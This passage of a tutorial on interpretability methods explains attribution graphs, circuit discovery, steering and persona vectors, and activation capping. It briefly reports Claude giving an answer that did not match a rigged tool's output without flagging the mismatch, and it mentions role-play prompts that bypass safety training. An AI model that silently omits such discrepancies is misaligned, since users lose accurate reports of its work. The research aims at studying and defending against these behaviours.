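4. Give the text to an ordinary language model without any activations and ask for the same kind of description.
5. Test the remaining claims by another method.

Sampling descriptions at neighbouring tokens is useful because repeated descriptions of one activation can repeat the same mistake. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims recurring across tokens were more likely to be true, but they could check this only for claims about the text, not for claims about the model's internal reasoning.

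Suppose a model answers "Sydney" when asked for Australia's capital, and 12 of 20 descriptions of its activation mention "Canberra" while one mentions a travel brochure. The user can ignore the brochure. "Canberra" looks more promising, but a language model given only the question will probably mention it too, because it can answer the question itself. To test whether the first model was using a representation of "Canberra", the user could remove that word's direction from the activation and measure how far the "Canberra" logit falls. The user would then need to compare this with the effect of removing an unrelated city's direction.

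Researchers can also run such a test with NLAs. In the rabbit couplet, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and altered related words in the description, then passed both versions through the reconstructor. They added the difference between the two vectors to Claude's activation at the end of the first line. When the added vector was strong enough, the second line no longer ended in "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The change succeeded only about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd. They also edited descriptions in another experiment to say that a choice was penalised instead of rewarded, which changed Claude's choice more effectively than adding a random vector.

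The researchers took a similar approach with an arithmetic problem whose correct answer was 491. They had rigged a calculation tool to return 492, but Claude reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. NLA descriptions suggested that Claude was relying on an answer it had already worked out. An attribution graph, which estimates how features influence one another and the output, supported this explanation. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active while Claude was still reading the problem, and they influenced the final answer more than the tool's result did. Some descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the token where Claude gave the answer, so the researchers concluded that Claude had registered the mismatch, not that it had planned to deceive the user.

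## Tracing the steps behind one answer

An attribution graph is a diagram showing estimated influences from the words of a prompt, through learned features, to the next token. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used one to check why Claude answered 491. An attribution graph shows many possible steps at once, including some the user may not have thought of, while activation patching tests one suspected component at a time.

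circuit-tracer, a free Python library, builds these graphs for open-weight models. Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski developed it with Anthropic researchers, and Neuronpedia offers a version that needs no code. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) describes the graphs as ones that "(partially) reveal" the steps behind an output.

### How circuit-tracer builds the graph

MLP layers make such graphs hard to build. A feature is usually spread over many neurons, each with its own nonlinear response, so an early feature's effect on a later one depends on what else is active. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda) addresses this problem with transcoders. Like a sparse autoencoder, a transcoder uses only a few active features at a time, but it predicts an MLP's output from its input instead of reconstructing the activation it receives.

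A per-layer transcoder approximates one MLP. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later layers.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, set out the procedure that circuit-tracer follows:

1. Replace the MLPs with transcoders.
2. Run the original model on the prompt, then hold its attention weights and normalisation factors fixed.
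3. At each layer and token, add back the difference between the MLP's real output and the transcoder's prediction. The graph shows each difference as an error node.
4. Calculate how much each active feature influences each later feature and the likeliest next tokens.
5. Remove the nodes and connections with little influence on the output.

After step 3, the substitute model produces exactly the same output as the original. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes that this holds only for the prompt being traced, because the corrections are specific to it. The corrections guarantee the match, so it is not evidence that the two models reach the answer in the same way.

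Step 4 uses the formula

influence of s on t = strength of s × weight from s to t

The weight measures how well the vector that feature s writes matches the direction that feature t reads. Suppose a "Dallas" feature has strength 4 and writes (1, 0.5), and a "Texas" feature at the same token reads along (0.6, 0.8). The weight is 1 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 1, so the influence is 4 × 1 = 4. If the "Texas" feature were at a later token, and an attention head carried the vector there unchanged with an attention weight of 0.5, the influence would be 2.

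The influences on a feature add up to its input, which determines its strength. If a "state" feature contributes 1.5 and an error node contributes −0.5, the total at "Texas" is 4 + 1.5 − 0.5 = 5. The influences can be added because steps 1 and 2 removed everything nonlinear between the features or held it constant.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so the program has to prune them. It ignores the sign of each influence and converts the influences on each node into shares that add up to 1. To find one node's total influence on another, it multiplies the shares along each path between them and adds the results. If "Dallas" supplies 60% of the input to "Texas", "Texas" supplies 50% of the input to "Austin", and "Dallas" also supplies 10% of the input to "Austin" directly, the total influence of "Dallas" on "Austin" is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.4. The program then keeps the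 most influential nodes, adding them in order until they account for a chosen share of the total influence.

Ameisen and colleagues give these results for one prompt that asks for an acronym:

| Share of influence kept | Nodes left | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

### How much of the answer the graph explains

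An error node has outgoing connections but no incoming ones, so a user tracing a path backward has to stop there. Two scores measure how much this limits tracing. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that can be traced back to the prompt rather than to an error node. The completeness score is the average share of each node's input that does not come from error nodes, with influential nodes counting more.

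Suppose "Austin" gets 90% of its input from "Texas" and 10% from an error node, and "Texas" gets 80% from "Dallas" and 20% from another error node. The replacement score is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The completeness score is higher because partly explained steps count toward it.

A cross-layer graph can trace much more of the influence on a model's output back to the prompt than a per-layer graph can. On one prompt from a patent document, Ameisen and colleagues' cross-layer graph scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement. The per-layer graph scored 0.78 and 0.37, so nearly two thirds of the influence on its output could not be traced to the prompt. But training cross-layer transcoders takes a lot of computing time, which Ameisen and colleagues estimate at about 210 hours on a data-centre graphics card for a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model.

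*circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) lists ready-made transcoders for Gemma 2 2B, a small Llama model, and Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The Neuronpedia page covers Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B, and Gemma 2 2B also runs on Google's free Colab service.

### The capital of the state containing Dallas

To try the method, a user can select Gemma 2 2B on Neuronpedia, type "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is" and click "Generate Graph". The graph takes a few seconds to generate, according to Lin's *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* (2025). Clicking a node shows its strongest connections and, for a feature, the texts that activate it most. The user can then pin important nodes and group similar ones into a "supernode".

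Hanna and colleagues link to a finished graph of this prompt. In it, six features from layers 4 to 20 at the token "Dallas" form a group called "Texas", and four features at the last token form a group for saying a capital city. The main path runs from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "Austin". In a joint report from five organisations, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues also found shortcuts in Gemma that lead from "Dallas" to "Austin" without passing through "Texas".

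The graph suggests that Gemma identifies the state before its capital. If so, replacing the Texas features with California features should change the answer to Sacramento. Hanna and colleagues found the California features by making a second graph for a prompt about Oakland. Then, on the Dallas prompt, they multiplied the Texas features by −4 and set the California features to 10 times their strength in the Oakland prompt. The results are for a slightly different wording, "Fact: The state containing Dallas has its capital in".

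| Next token | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Austin | 44.1% | 8.7% |
| Sacramento | Below the top five (at most 3.6%) | 30.3% |
| San | Below the top five (at most 3.6%) | 11.2% |
| not | 7.7% | 7.7% |
| the | 5.3% | 4.1% |

The prediction was correct, and merely disrupting the model would be unlikely to produce the capital of the inserted state. But "San" also rose, perhaps as the start of San Francisco or San Diego, so the California features may promote Californian place names in general as well as supplying the state for the next step. Asking for the state's largest city or governor would help separate these effects. If the features represent the state, the answers should change to Los Angeles and the governor of California.

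"Austin" kept 8.7%, which is consistent with the shortcuts but could also mean that the intervention did not fully remove Texas. The multipliers are also far outside the features' normal range. Ameisen and colleagues often needed similarly strong changes and think this is because features capture only part of the mechanism. A useful control would be to suppress Texas alone, then boost an unrelated group of features by the same factor.

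Ameisen and colleagues point out that if feature A feeds directly into feature B, suppressing A will nearly always weaken B, because the intervention repeats the calculation that produced the connection. That result is therefore weak confirmation, and researchers need to check whether the change also reaches features further along the path and the output.

### What the analyst decides

A person interprets the connections that the program calculates. Even the label of a single feature can depend on the labelling method. For example, feature 5943 in layer 21 belongs to the "say a capital city" group in the Dallas graph. Lin reports that Neuronpedia's old labelling program described it as a mix of locations, political words and code. A newer program, which also uses the tokens a feature promotes, labelled it "cities".

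Grouping leaves even more room for judgement. The analyst chooses which features belong together, which paths to show, how strongly to change a group and at which layers. In their "Michael Jordan" group, Ameisen and colleagues included a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to his name. They also left out parts of graphs that were necessary but uninteresting, such as features indicating that a prompt is a maths problem, and did not measure how much of the output the remaining diagram explained. When intervening, they typically tried several layer ranges and reported the one with the largest effect, which makes success more likely.

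*Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes grouping features automatically to reduce manual work. Ameisen and colleagues had tried automatic clustering but found no method that produced all the groups they needed. A user can make these choices easier to check by recording the groups and the expected result before intervening, and by sharing the full graph along with the simplified diagram.

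### Where the graph can mislead

The graph describes the substitute model. Without error corrections, Ameisen and colleagues' best substitute for an 18-layer research model predicted the same next token as the original on only 50% of test prompts. The prompts were harder than average because the researchers excluded tokens that the original predicted with high confidence.

They also tested the connections by switching off features in the original model. Across 20 prompts, the estimated influence of one feature on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. When they disturbed both models in the same way, the changes pointed in similar directions one layer later, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The differences grew over further layers, so a connection between neighbouring steps is more reliable than a long chain.

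A simpler graph may leave out real steps. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph included a path through seven Copenhagen features in a row, while the cross-layer graph reduced them to features in layer 1. If the original model builds up its representation of Copenhagen over many layers, the cross-layer graph leaves out those steps.

Results from one prompt may not generalise to others. Lindsey and colleagues compare a graph to a record of a single run of a program. A graph can show how a model calculated 57 + 39, but not directly how it adds numbers in general. When Ameisen and colleagues collected 12 prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completed with "during", no single feature was active on all of them. A user who found a "say 'during'" feature in one graph might wrongly assume that the model always uses it to produce the word.

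A graph also normally omits inactive features, even when their inactivity affects the answer. Claude has features for being unable to answer, and recognising a famous name suppresses them. Ameisen and colleagues found this by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan and an invented person, Michael Batkin. A graph for the Jordan prompt alone would not show the suppressed features.

Error nodes can make it impossible to trace the steps behind an answer. When the researchers gave Claude a request for malware with scrambled spelling and capitals, almost all the nodes at the scrambled words were error nodes, so they could not trace why it refused. Pruning causes a similar problem on a smaller scale. If 200 features each contribute 0.1% of the influence, removing them all discards 20%, although none looks important individually. Raising the pruning threshold to bring these features back can show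 whether the main path still dominates.

### Why information moved

Holding attention fixed also leaves out why a head attends to one word rather than another. Ameisen and colleagues use the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". The graph shows that information from the first "Sally" increases the score of "Sally" as the next word, but not that a head attended to "Sally" because the word before it was also "Aunt".

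The same problem appears in a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended. The graph traces Claude's answer, "B", to a feature at the correct option but does not show how the model identified 1945 as correct.

A head's attention score can also be broken down into contributions from pairs of features, because the score is the dot product of a query and a key, and features contribute to both. Suppose the query at the final "Aunt" contains 3 units of "the current word is Aunt", and the key at "Sally" contains 2 units of "the previous word was Aunt". If the head's matrices give this pair a weight of 0.5, the pair adds 3 × 2 × 0.5 = 3 to the score. The number of pairs makes this difficult, since with 100 active features at each token, a single head has 10,000 pairs for every two tokens.

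Hanna and colleagues cite work by Kamath and colleagues (2025) that extends attribution graphs to attention. Nobody had reproduced such an extension on open models when Lindsey and colleagues wrote their joint report. Neuronpedia has since announced circuit tracing with attention in the 2026 newsletter by Lin, Chanin and Hanna. Users of the original method can still find the relevant heads by patching, then change an earlier word and see whether the heads' attention shifts.

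### Automated circuit discovery with CircuitKIT

An attribution graph explains a model's answer to one prompt in terms of features. Automated circuit discovery looks for the heads and MLPs that a behaviour depends on across many prompts. Wang and colleagues did this search by hand for the John and Mary task. CircuitKIT is a Python library that collects 13 discovery methods and several ways to test their results. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) shows that finding and evaluating a circuit with the library takes four lines of code. Version 1.0 requires the older TransformerLens 2, and CircuitKIT's licence allows free research use but not commercial use.

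Most of the methods need pairs of clean and corrupted prompts. The user can supply a spreadsheet and a template, such as "The capital of {country} is", and the library fills in the prompts and discards pairs in which the two prompts have different numbers of tokens. It can also check beforehand whether the data are suitable, for example whether the model usually answers correctly.

Edge attribution patching (EAP), one of the fastest methods, estimates the effect of a patch by multiplying the difference between the clean and corrupted activations by the rate at which the output changes:

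score = (clean − corrupted) × slope at the clean activation

This can fail when the output has levelled off. Suppose an activation is 2 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted one, and the output equals the activation up to 1, then stays at 1. The true effect of the patch is 1, but the slope at 2 is zero, so EAP gives a score of 0. EAP-IG, the recommended default, averages the slope along the path between the two runs. Here the average is 0.5, so the score is 2 × 0.5 = 1.

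Adding up scores over a whole text can also hide a connection that matters at only one position. For example, a connection that scores 5 at one token and 0 elsewhere would rank below one that scores 1 at each of 10 tokens. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) describes this problem and a method that scores each position separately.

CircuitKIT has six main checks. Two measure how much of the behaviour remains when only the circuit works normally. The patching check replaces activations in the rest of the model with activations from corrupted prompts, while the ablation check replaces them with zeros or averages. The other four test whether the circuit stays similar when the data are resampled, survives rewording, outperforms random circuits of the same size, and works on a related task.

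Seth and colleagues ran six methods on the John and Mary task in GPT-2 small and counted how many of 15 heads from Wang and colleagues' circuit appeared among each method's top-ranked components:

| Method | Patching score | Ablation score | Known heads found | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 1.000 | 0.883 | 9 | 66 |
| EAP-IG | 1.000 | 0.698 | 9 | 87 |
| EAP-GP, which follows a curved path | 1.000 | 0.217 | 10 | 140 |
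| ACDC, which removes connections one by one | 0.208 | 0.039 | 2 | 3,322 |
| IBCircuit, which trains a mask | 0.490 | 0.709 | 5 | 63 |
| CD-T, which splits activations into relevant and irrelevant parts | 0.894 | 1.000 | 0 | 25 |

ACDC's low scores may partly reflect the requirement that all circuits be the same size, which does not suit that method. The two faithfulness scores can also differ widely. On a refusal task in a small Qwen model, a circuit preserved 85% of the difference between harmful and harmless requests in the patching check. With the rest of the model set to zero, the same circuit leaned further towards complying with harmful requests than the full model did with harmless ones.

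Stability scores also need to be compared with chance. In tests on six model families, EAP-IG circuits found from different samples had an overlap of 0.80 to 0.92, measured as shared components divided by all components in either circuit. At the setting used, a circuit keeps about 70% of the model's components, so two random circuits would have an expected overlap of about 0.49 / 0.91 = 0.54. The method is more consistent than chance, but by less than the overlap figures alone suggest.

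### Different circuits for the same behaviour

CD-T passed both faithfulness checks on the John and Mary task, but its top 15 components included 12 MLPs and none of the known heads. This suggests that good scores do not identify a unique circuit. However, if each circuit keeps about 70% of the model's components, any two circuits must share at least 40% of them, so the known heads may still be in the CD-T circuit at a lower rank. The result shows disagreement about which components matter most rather than two completely separate mechanisms.

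In principle, separate circuits can reproduce the same behaviour. If two heads send the same signal and one is enough, as in the earlier patching example, a circuit with either head alone is faithful but leaves out part of what the model does.

Different procedures can also produce the same behaviour. If a model answers "yes" when exactly one of two facts is true, it might check that at least one is true and that they are not both true. Or it might check for two cases separately: the first fact without the second, and the second without the first. Both procedures give the same answers for all four combinations of facts, so only the internal activations can distinguish them. A component that responds only when both facts are true would be evidence for the first procedure.

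An explanation can be useful even if it isn't the only one that fits. Wang and colleagues' circuit was incomplete, yet it correctly predicted that repeating "Mary" would make GPT-2 choose the wrong name more often. A researcher can directly test whether a circuit helps predict or change a model's behaviour, but has to rule out the alternatives before claiming that the circuit is the way the model produces an answer.

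Seth and colleagues show why such tests are necessary. They removed 30% of a Llama model's structure, using different methods to decide what to keep, and measured its accuracy on yes-or-no reading questions. The model kept 98.6% of its original accuracy with IBCircuit but only 57.1% with EAP-IG, little more than the 51.9% it kept with random removal. Across ten selection methods, those with higher patching scores tended to leave the model less accurate (rank correlation −0.78), though this was for one model and one task. Using circuits to choose which 30% of the weights to train gave practically the same average accuracy across 16 comparisons as choosing at random.

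## Steering behaviour while the model runs

Steering adds a vector to a model's activations during a run to change how it behaves. It is meant to produce a different kind of answer, such as a more sceptical or playful one, whereas ablation and patching usually test an explanation of an answer the model already gives. Unlike fine-tuning, steering has no lasting effect on the model.

### Building and adding the vector

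To make a chat model less inclined to agree with false claims, a user could:

1. Write two sets of prompts that differ in the behaviour, such as the same 20 questions under a system prompt that demands agreement and under one that asks for honest views.
2. Run the model on both sets and save the residual stream at one layer.
3. Subtract the average activation of the honest set from that of the agreeable set, as for a difference-of-means probe. The result is the steering vector, v.
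4. Add v, multiplied by a chosen strength, to the residual stream at that layer in later runs.

In symbols,

h′ = h + αv

where h is the original activation and α is the strength. A positive α makes the model more agreeable and a negative α makes it less so.

The choice of tokens in step 2 matters a lot. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) compared several choices in three models, using the best layers and strength for each. Vectors from the last token of the prompt succeeded 47.6% of the time on average, compared with 19.8% for vectors averaged over the answer. The layer matters too, but the same one often works for many behaviours. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024), Tan, Chanin and colleagues tried every layer and chose layer 13 for all their tests of Llama-2-7b-Chat.

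### What happens as the strength grows

A strength of 2 can mean different things in different tools, because some scale the steering vector to length 1 and others keep its original length. Settings are easier to compare when the added vector's length is given as a percentage of the activation's length.

Take an activation of (100, 0) and a steering direction of (0, 1). The next layer normalises the residual stream before reading it, which this example represents by scaling the result back to a length of 100:

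| Length of added vector | Sum | What the next layer reads |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | (100, 5) | (99.9, 5.0) |
| 50% | (100, 50) | (89.4, 44.7) |
| 200% | (100, 200) | (44.7, 89.4) |

If the added vector is 5% as large as the activation, the layer receives almost the same input as before, and the reply often changes little or not at all. At 50%, the original activation is still larger, but the new behaviour may be obvious. At 200%, the added vector outweighs the original activation, and the model is likely to repeat itself or write nonsense. These are rough expectations, since the effect also depends on the model, the layer, and how many layers and tokens the user steers.

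*Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) found that the target concept appeared most often at about 40% of the range of steering strengths tested. Text stayed fluent up to that point, then fluency collapsed. The best strength may therefore be close to the point where the text starts to break down, so testing several strengths is safer than raising the strength until the effect looks impressive.

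### Clamping a feature and capping a direction

Ordinary steering adds the same vector whether or not the concept is already present. Clamping instead sets a sparse-autoencoder feature to a fixed strength. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, describe the steps. The program encodes the activation as features, changes one feature's strength, and decodes the result. It then adds back the part of the original activation that the autoencoder had failed to reconstruct. The steps reduce to

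x′ = x + (target strength − current strength) × d

where d is the feature's decoder direction. If x = (5, 3), d = (0.6, 0.8) and the feature's current strength is 2, clamping it to 10 adds 8 × d and gives (9.8, 9.4). Clamping it to 0 gives (3.8, 1.4), which removes the feature's contribution. Swapping "spider" for "ant" along Jacobian-lens directions likewise depended on how much of each concept was present.

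Activation capping changes an activation only when it leaves a chosen range along a direction. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, use the formula

h′ = h − v × min(h · v − τ, 0)

where v has length 1 and τ is the threshold. With v = (1, 0) and τ = 4, an activation of (6, 2) stays the same because its reading of 6 is above the threshold. An activation of (1, 2) has a reading of 1, so the formula raises it to (4, 2). Despite the name, this version sets a minimum. Replacing "min" with "max" sets a maximum.

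*A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) combines ordinary steering with two corrections. One keeps the activation's reading along the steering direction within a range, and the other restores the activation's original length. Length matters because doubling it roughly halves the influence of whatever later layers add. The corrections improved results enough to become the paper's default.

### Persona vectors

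Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025 to monitor and control traits such as malice, sycophancy and a tendency to make up facts. *Steering at the Source* (Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. The model answers each of 20 questions under five pairs of system prompts, with one prompt in each pair encouraging the trait and the other discouraging it, which produces 200 replies. The vector is the difference between the average activations over the two sets of replies. Chen and colleagues found that it worked best at layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B for most traits, and at layer 16 of Llama-3.1-8B.

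Adding the vector strengthens the trait and subtracting it weakens the trait. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, notes that subtraction could also counter traits that fine-tuning introduced by accident.

Izawa and colleagues tested the side effects of steering on both models with six traits, including humour and passion. Coherence fell as the strength rose, and it fell sooner when they amplified a trait than when they suppressed it. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, changed by no more than 0.5% for every trait except making up facts, even at strengths where the models' replies were incoherent, so a stable MMLU score is poor evidence that steering has done no harm. The scores probably stayed stable because a multiple-choice question needs only a short answer, while errors in a long reply can build on each other.

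*Mind the Performance Gap* (2026) found that more coherent replies tended to be more accurate when steering features in two Llama models. The least coherent replies were accurate 30% to 35% of the time, and the most coherent 70% to 90%. However, the correlation across individual replies was only about 0.3, and a hard question could lower both coherence and accuracy even if steering did no damage.

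Izawa and colleagues reduced the loss of coherence by steering only three attention heads instead of the whole residual stream. With coherence kept at 80 or more out of 100, the highest average humour score they reached in Qwen was 17.8 with the usual method and 60.7 with the three heads. Across both models and all six traits, steering the heads did best in 20 of 24 comparisons with other places to steer.

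They also zeroed these heads and similar ones in two other layers of Qwen while using a system prompt to request a trait. The trait scores dropped sharply, but not when they zeroed random heads instead. This is better evidence than steering alone that the model uses these heads to express the traits.

### The Assistant Axis

Lu and colleagues looked for a direction in a model's activations that separates its usual assistant character from other characters. They tested Gemma 2 27B, Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B on 275 roles, such as consultant, bard and ghost. For each role, they combined five system prompts with 240 questions to get 1,200 replies, and a language model judged how fully each reply adopted the role. The direction is the average activation for the model's normal replies minus the average across the roles it fully adopted.

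In the middle layer of each model, the direction along which the roles differed most from each other had a cosine similarity of more than 0.71 with the axis. This direction was computed without the normal replies, so such a close match would be unlikely if the axis reflected only a quirk of those replies.

Steering away from the assistant end made the models more likely to claim to be someone else. When asked for its name while playing a debugger, Qwen normally said it was Qwen, but with steering it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. Stronger steering often produced mystical or theatrical prose. Steering towards the assistant end reduced harmful replies to prompts that assign the model a character to bypass its safety training. Without steering, these prompts succeeded 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, depending on the model.

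The models also moved away from the assistant end without such prompts, especially in conversations about emotional problems or AI consciousness. To limit this, the researchers capped activations in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. They set the threshold at the 25th percentile of readings from their role-play data, which was close to the average reading for normal replies.

Capping reduced harmful replies by nearly 60% with little or no loss on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence. The researchers chose the layers and threshold based on results from these same tests, so performance on new tests could be worse. Chanin and colleagues announced a Neuronpedia demo where anyone can compare the normal and capped versions of Llama on their own conversations. They warn that users can still get harmful replies from the capped model.

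The threshold may not suit other languages. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (Yoo, Rozen and Harris, 2026) built an axis for each of 31 languages in Qwen3 32B. Their cosine similarity with the English axis ranged from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish. Two separate runs in Swahili agreed at 0.886, so noise alone is unlikely to explain the low Swahili figure.

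In all 30 other languages, the model's normal activations fell below the English threshold on average, so capping would change them even in an ordinary conversation. The comparison measured only activations, not whether replies would get worse, but it is a good reason to calibrate and test the cap in the language where it will be used.

### Comparison with prompting and fine-tuning

A user who wants a model to mention baseball can ask for it in the prompt. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared prompting with steering and fine-tuning on Gemma 2 chat models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. The models had to follow ordinary instructions while working a given concept into the reply, with 500 concepts for each of four model layers. For the prompting method, another language model wrote a prompt that asked for the concept.

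A judge model scored each reply 0, 1 or 2 on each of three criteria, which were expressing the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, which is low if any one score is low. A reply with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets 3 / (1/2 + 1/2 + 1) = 1.5, and one with scores of 2, 2 and 0 gets 0. For each steering method and concept, the researchers used half of the instructions to choose the steering strength and the other half to test it. They also measured how well some methods detected a concept in text.

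| Method | Detecting the concept (AUROC) | Producing it (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT, which learns to edit activations | Not tested | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning, 2B model and 20 concepts only | Not tested | 0.676 |
| LoRA, fine-tuning through a few added weights | Not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a vector trained to detect and steer | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
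| Sparse-autoencoder feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Here too, the linear probe detected concepts well but steered poorly. ReFT-r1, the researchers' own method, trains a vector for both detection and steering, which helped. With every method, the model followed instructions less well as the steering strength increased.

Jørgensen and Hansen argue that the *AxBench* benchmark underrated sparse autoencoders because the features had poor labels. They relabelled features in the 9-billion-parameter model using tags from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and chose a separate strength for each feature. The best features then scored close to the benchmark's LoRA result, but still below prompting.

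That comparison favours the features in two ways. The researchers started with features that matched a tag well, whereas a user usually starts with a concept and may find no good feature for it. The LoRA score also came from the old labels, and prompting scored higher on the new ones, which suggests that the new concepts were easier. The study shows that better labels make features more useful for steering, but Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering with features as a form of controlled damage and consider it more useful for research than for products.

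Steering sometimes works better than prompting. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) tested steering towards seven types of question. Prompting did relatively well on two types and worse than steering on the other five. A beginner should try a prompt first and use steering if the prompt fails or if the aim is to study the model's internal directions.

### Inputs that move the wrong way

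Steering can improve the average result and still fail on many questions. If it raises the desired answer's logit by 2 on 60 questions and lowers it by 1 on another 40, the average gain is 0.8, even though the logit fell on 40% of the questions.

Tan and colleagues looked for this problem in 40 datasets, using Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat. Each question offered two answers, one of which showed the target behaviour. The researchers measured the logit difference between the answers at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. The slope of a line through these points shows how well steering worked. If the difference is 1.0 at a strength of −1, 1.5 at 0 and 2.0 at 1, the slope is 0.5. A negative slope means steering has the opposite of the intended effect.

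Every dataset had some questions with negative slopes, and in several datasets almost half the questions did. Part of the variation came from whether the target answer was labelled A or B. Some behaviours were easier to steer towards A and others towards B, even though the researchers had balanced the letters when building the vectors. The vectors usually still worked with different system or user prompts, but less well on average.

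Researchers disagree about whether a user can spot a bad vector in advance. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* reports that steering works better when the activation differences from individual prompt pairs point in similar directions, and when the two sets of activations are clearly separate. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found no meaningful relationship between the size of the average activation difference and steering quality across 50 behaviours.

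The two results may be compatible, because they measure different things. If two pairs of prompts both give a difference of (3, 0), the average is (3, 0). Differences of (10, 5) and (−4, −5) have the same average, but they point in almost opposite directions, so the average vector describes neither pair well. Checking whether the pairs agree takes little compute, but it doesn't replace a test on new questions that counts how many moved the wrong way.

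### What successful steering shows

If a vector works, adding it at that strength can cause the behaviour. The model may normally produce the behaviour in a different way.

*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) tests activation steering on two tasks. Qwen had to put words into the past tense, and Llama had to translate English words into Spanish. The prompts contained examples with shuffled answers, which obscured the task. The researchers then added a vector built from prompts with correct examples. For comparison, they copied in activations from a correct prompt at the same layer and every later one. The vector achieved 54% of the effect of this copying in Qwen and 82% in Llama.

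But in Qwen, the vector was 77 times as long as the typical difference between activations from correct and shuffled prompts, and in Llama it was 26 times as long. When it was scaled down to that typical length, it had almost no effect. Replacing the activation at that one layer with the one from a correct prompt achieved less than 2% of the reference effect. In these two cases, steering worked without recreating the activation that the model normally has when it does the task.

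A stronger test checks whether later steps use the edited value correctly. If a model is keeping a count that has reached 3, and an edit changes the count to 6, the model should answer 8 if then told to add 2, and 12 if told to double the count. If the steering vector only favours the output "8", the model would answer 8 both times.

Shih and colleagues ran a similar test on models they had trained to track a changing state and write it down after each move. They edited the activation where the model had written the state but left the text unchanged. In two versions of the task, a Qwen model applied the next move to the edited state 80% and 91% of the time, compared with about 2% after edits in random directions. When the next move was changed, the answer changed to match, so the model was using the edited value as the current state.

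Successful steering also doesn't show that the vector's label is complete. Like a probe, the vector can pick up differences between the two sets of prompts that the user didn't intend. When Yoo and colleagues read Qwen's assistant axes with the Jacobian lens, they found words related to assistance at the assistant end and mostly Chinese literary terms at the other. Steering away from the assistant may therefore also push the model towards a literary style.

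### Controls

If a steering vector raises the share of replies that accept a false claim from 20% to 65%, the first control is to add random vectors of the same length at the same layer and tokens. An average of 22% across 20 random vectors would mean that the direction matters, while an average of 50% would mean that most of the effect comes from disrupting the model.

Random vectors are a fairly weak control because they barely overlap with the directions the model uses. A stricter control is a vector built in the same way for another behaviour, such as formality, and scaled to the same length. In Shih and colleagues' experiments, Llama responded selectively to the vector for its task, but Qwen also responded to several other structured vectors of the same length, which a test with only random vectors could have missed.

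Testing the steered model on unrelated tasks shows what else the vector changes. Some of these tasks should need long replies, since Izawa and colleagues' models kept their MMLU scores while losing coherence. Scoring fluency at every steering strength shows where the text starts to degrade. The judge should see only the reply, as in *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, so that the score isn't influenced by knowing the strength or the target concept.

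The user should choose which replies to show at random, before reading them. Fifty replies at each of ten strengths make 500. If 1% look like striking successes by chance, the user will have about five to quote even if the vector does nothing. Twenty randomly chosen replies at one strength, shown next to the unsteered replies to the same prompts, give readers a much better idea of how often the vector works.

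## Changing the weights and comparing the model before and after

Unlike steering, changing the weights alters every later run and produces a new model that the user can save and share. The user can calculate a small change that rewrites one fact, or train the model further on examples. Both methods can affect behaviour the user did not mean to change, so the user has to compare the model before and after.

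### Rewriting one fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They first used causal tracing, a form of activation patching, to look for where GPT-2 XL recalls facts. They added noise to the embeddings of a subject such as "The Space Needle", so that the model no longer predicted "Seattle", and then restored one activation at a time to its value without the noise. Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream after layer 15 at the subject's last token recovered 8.7 points. Restoring MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs.

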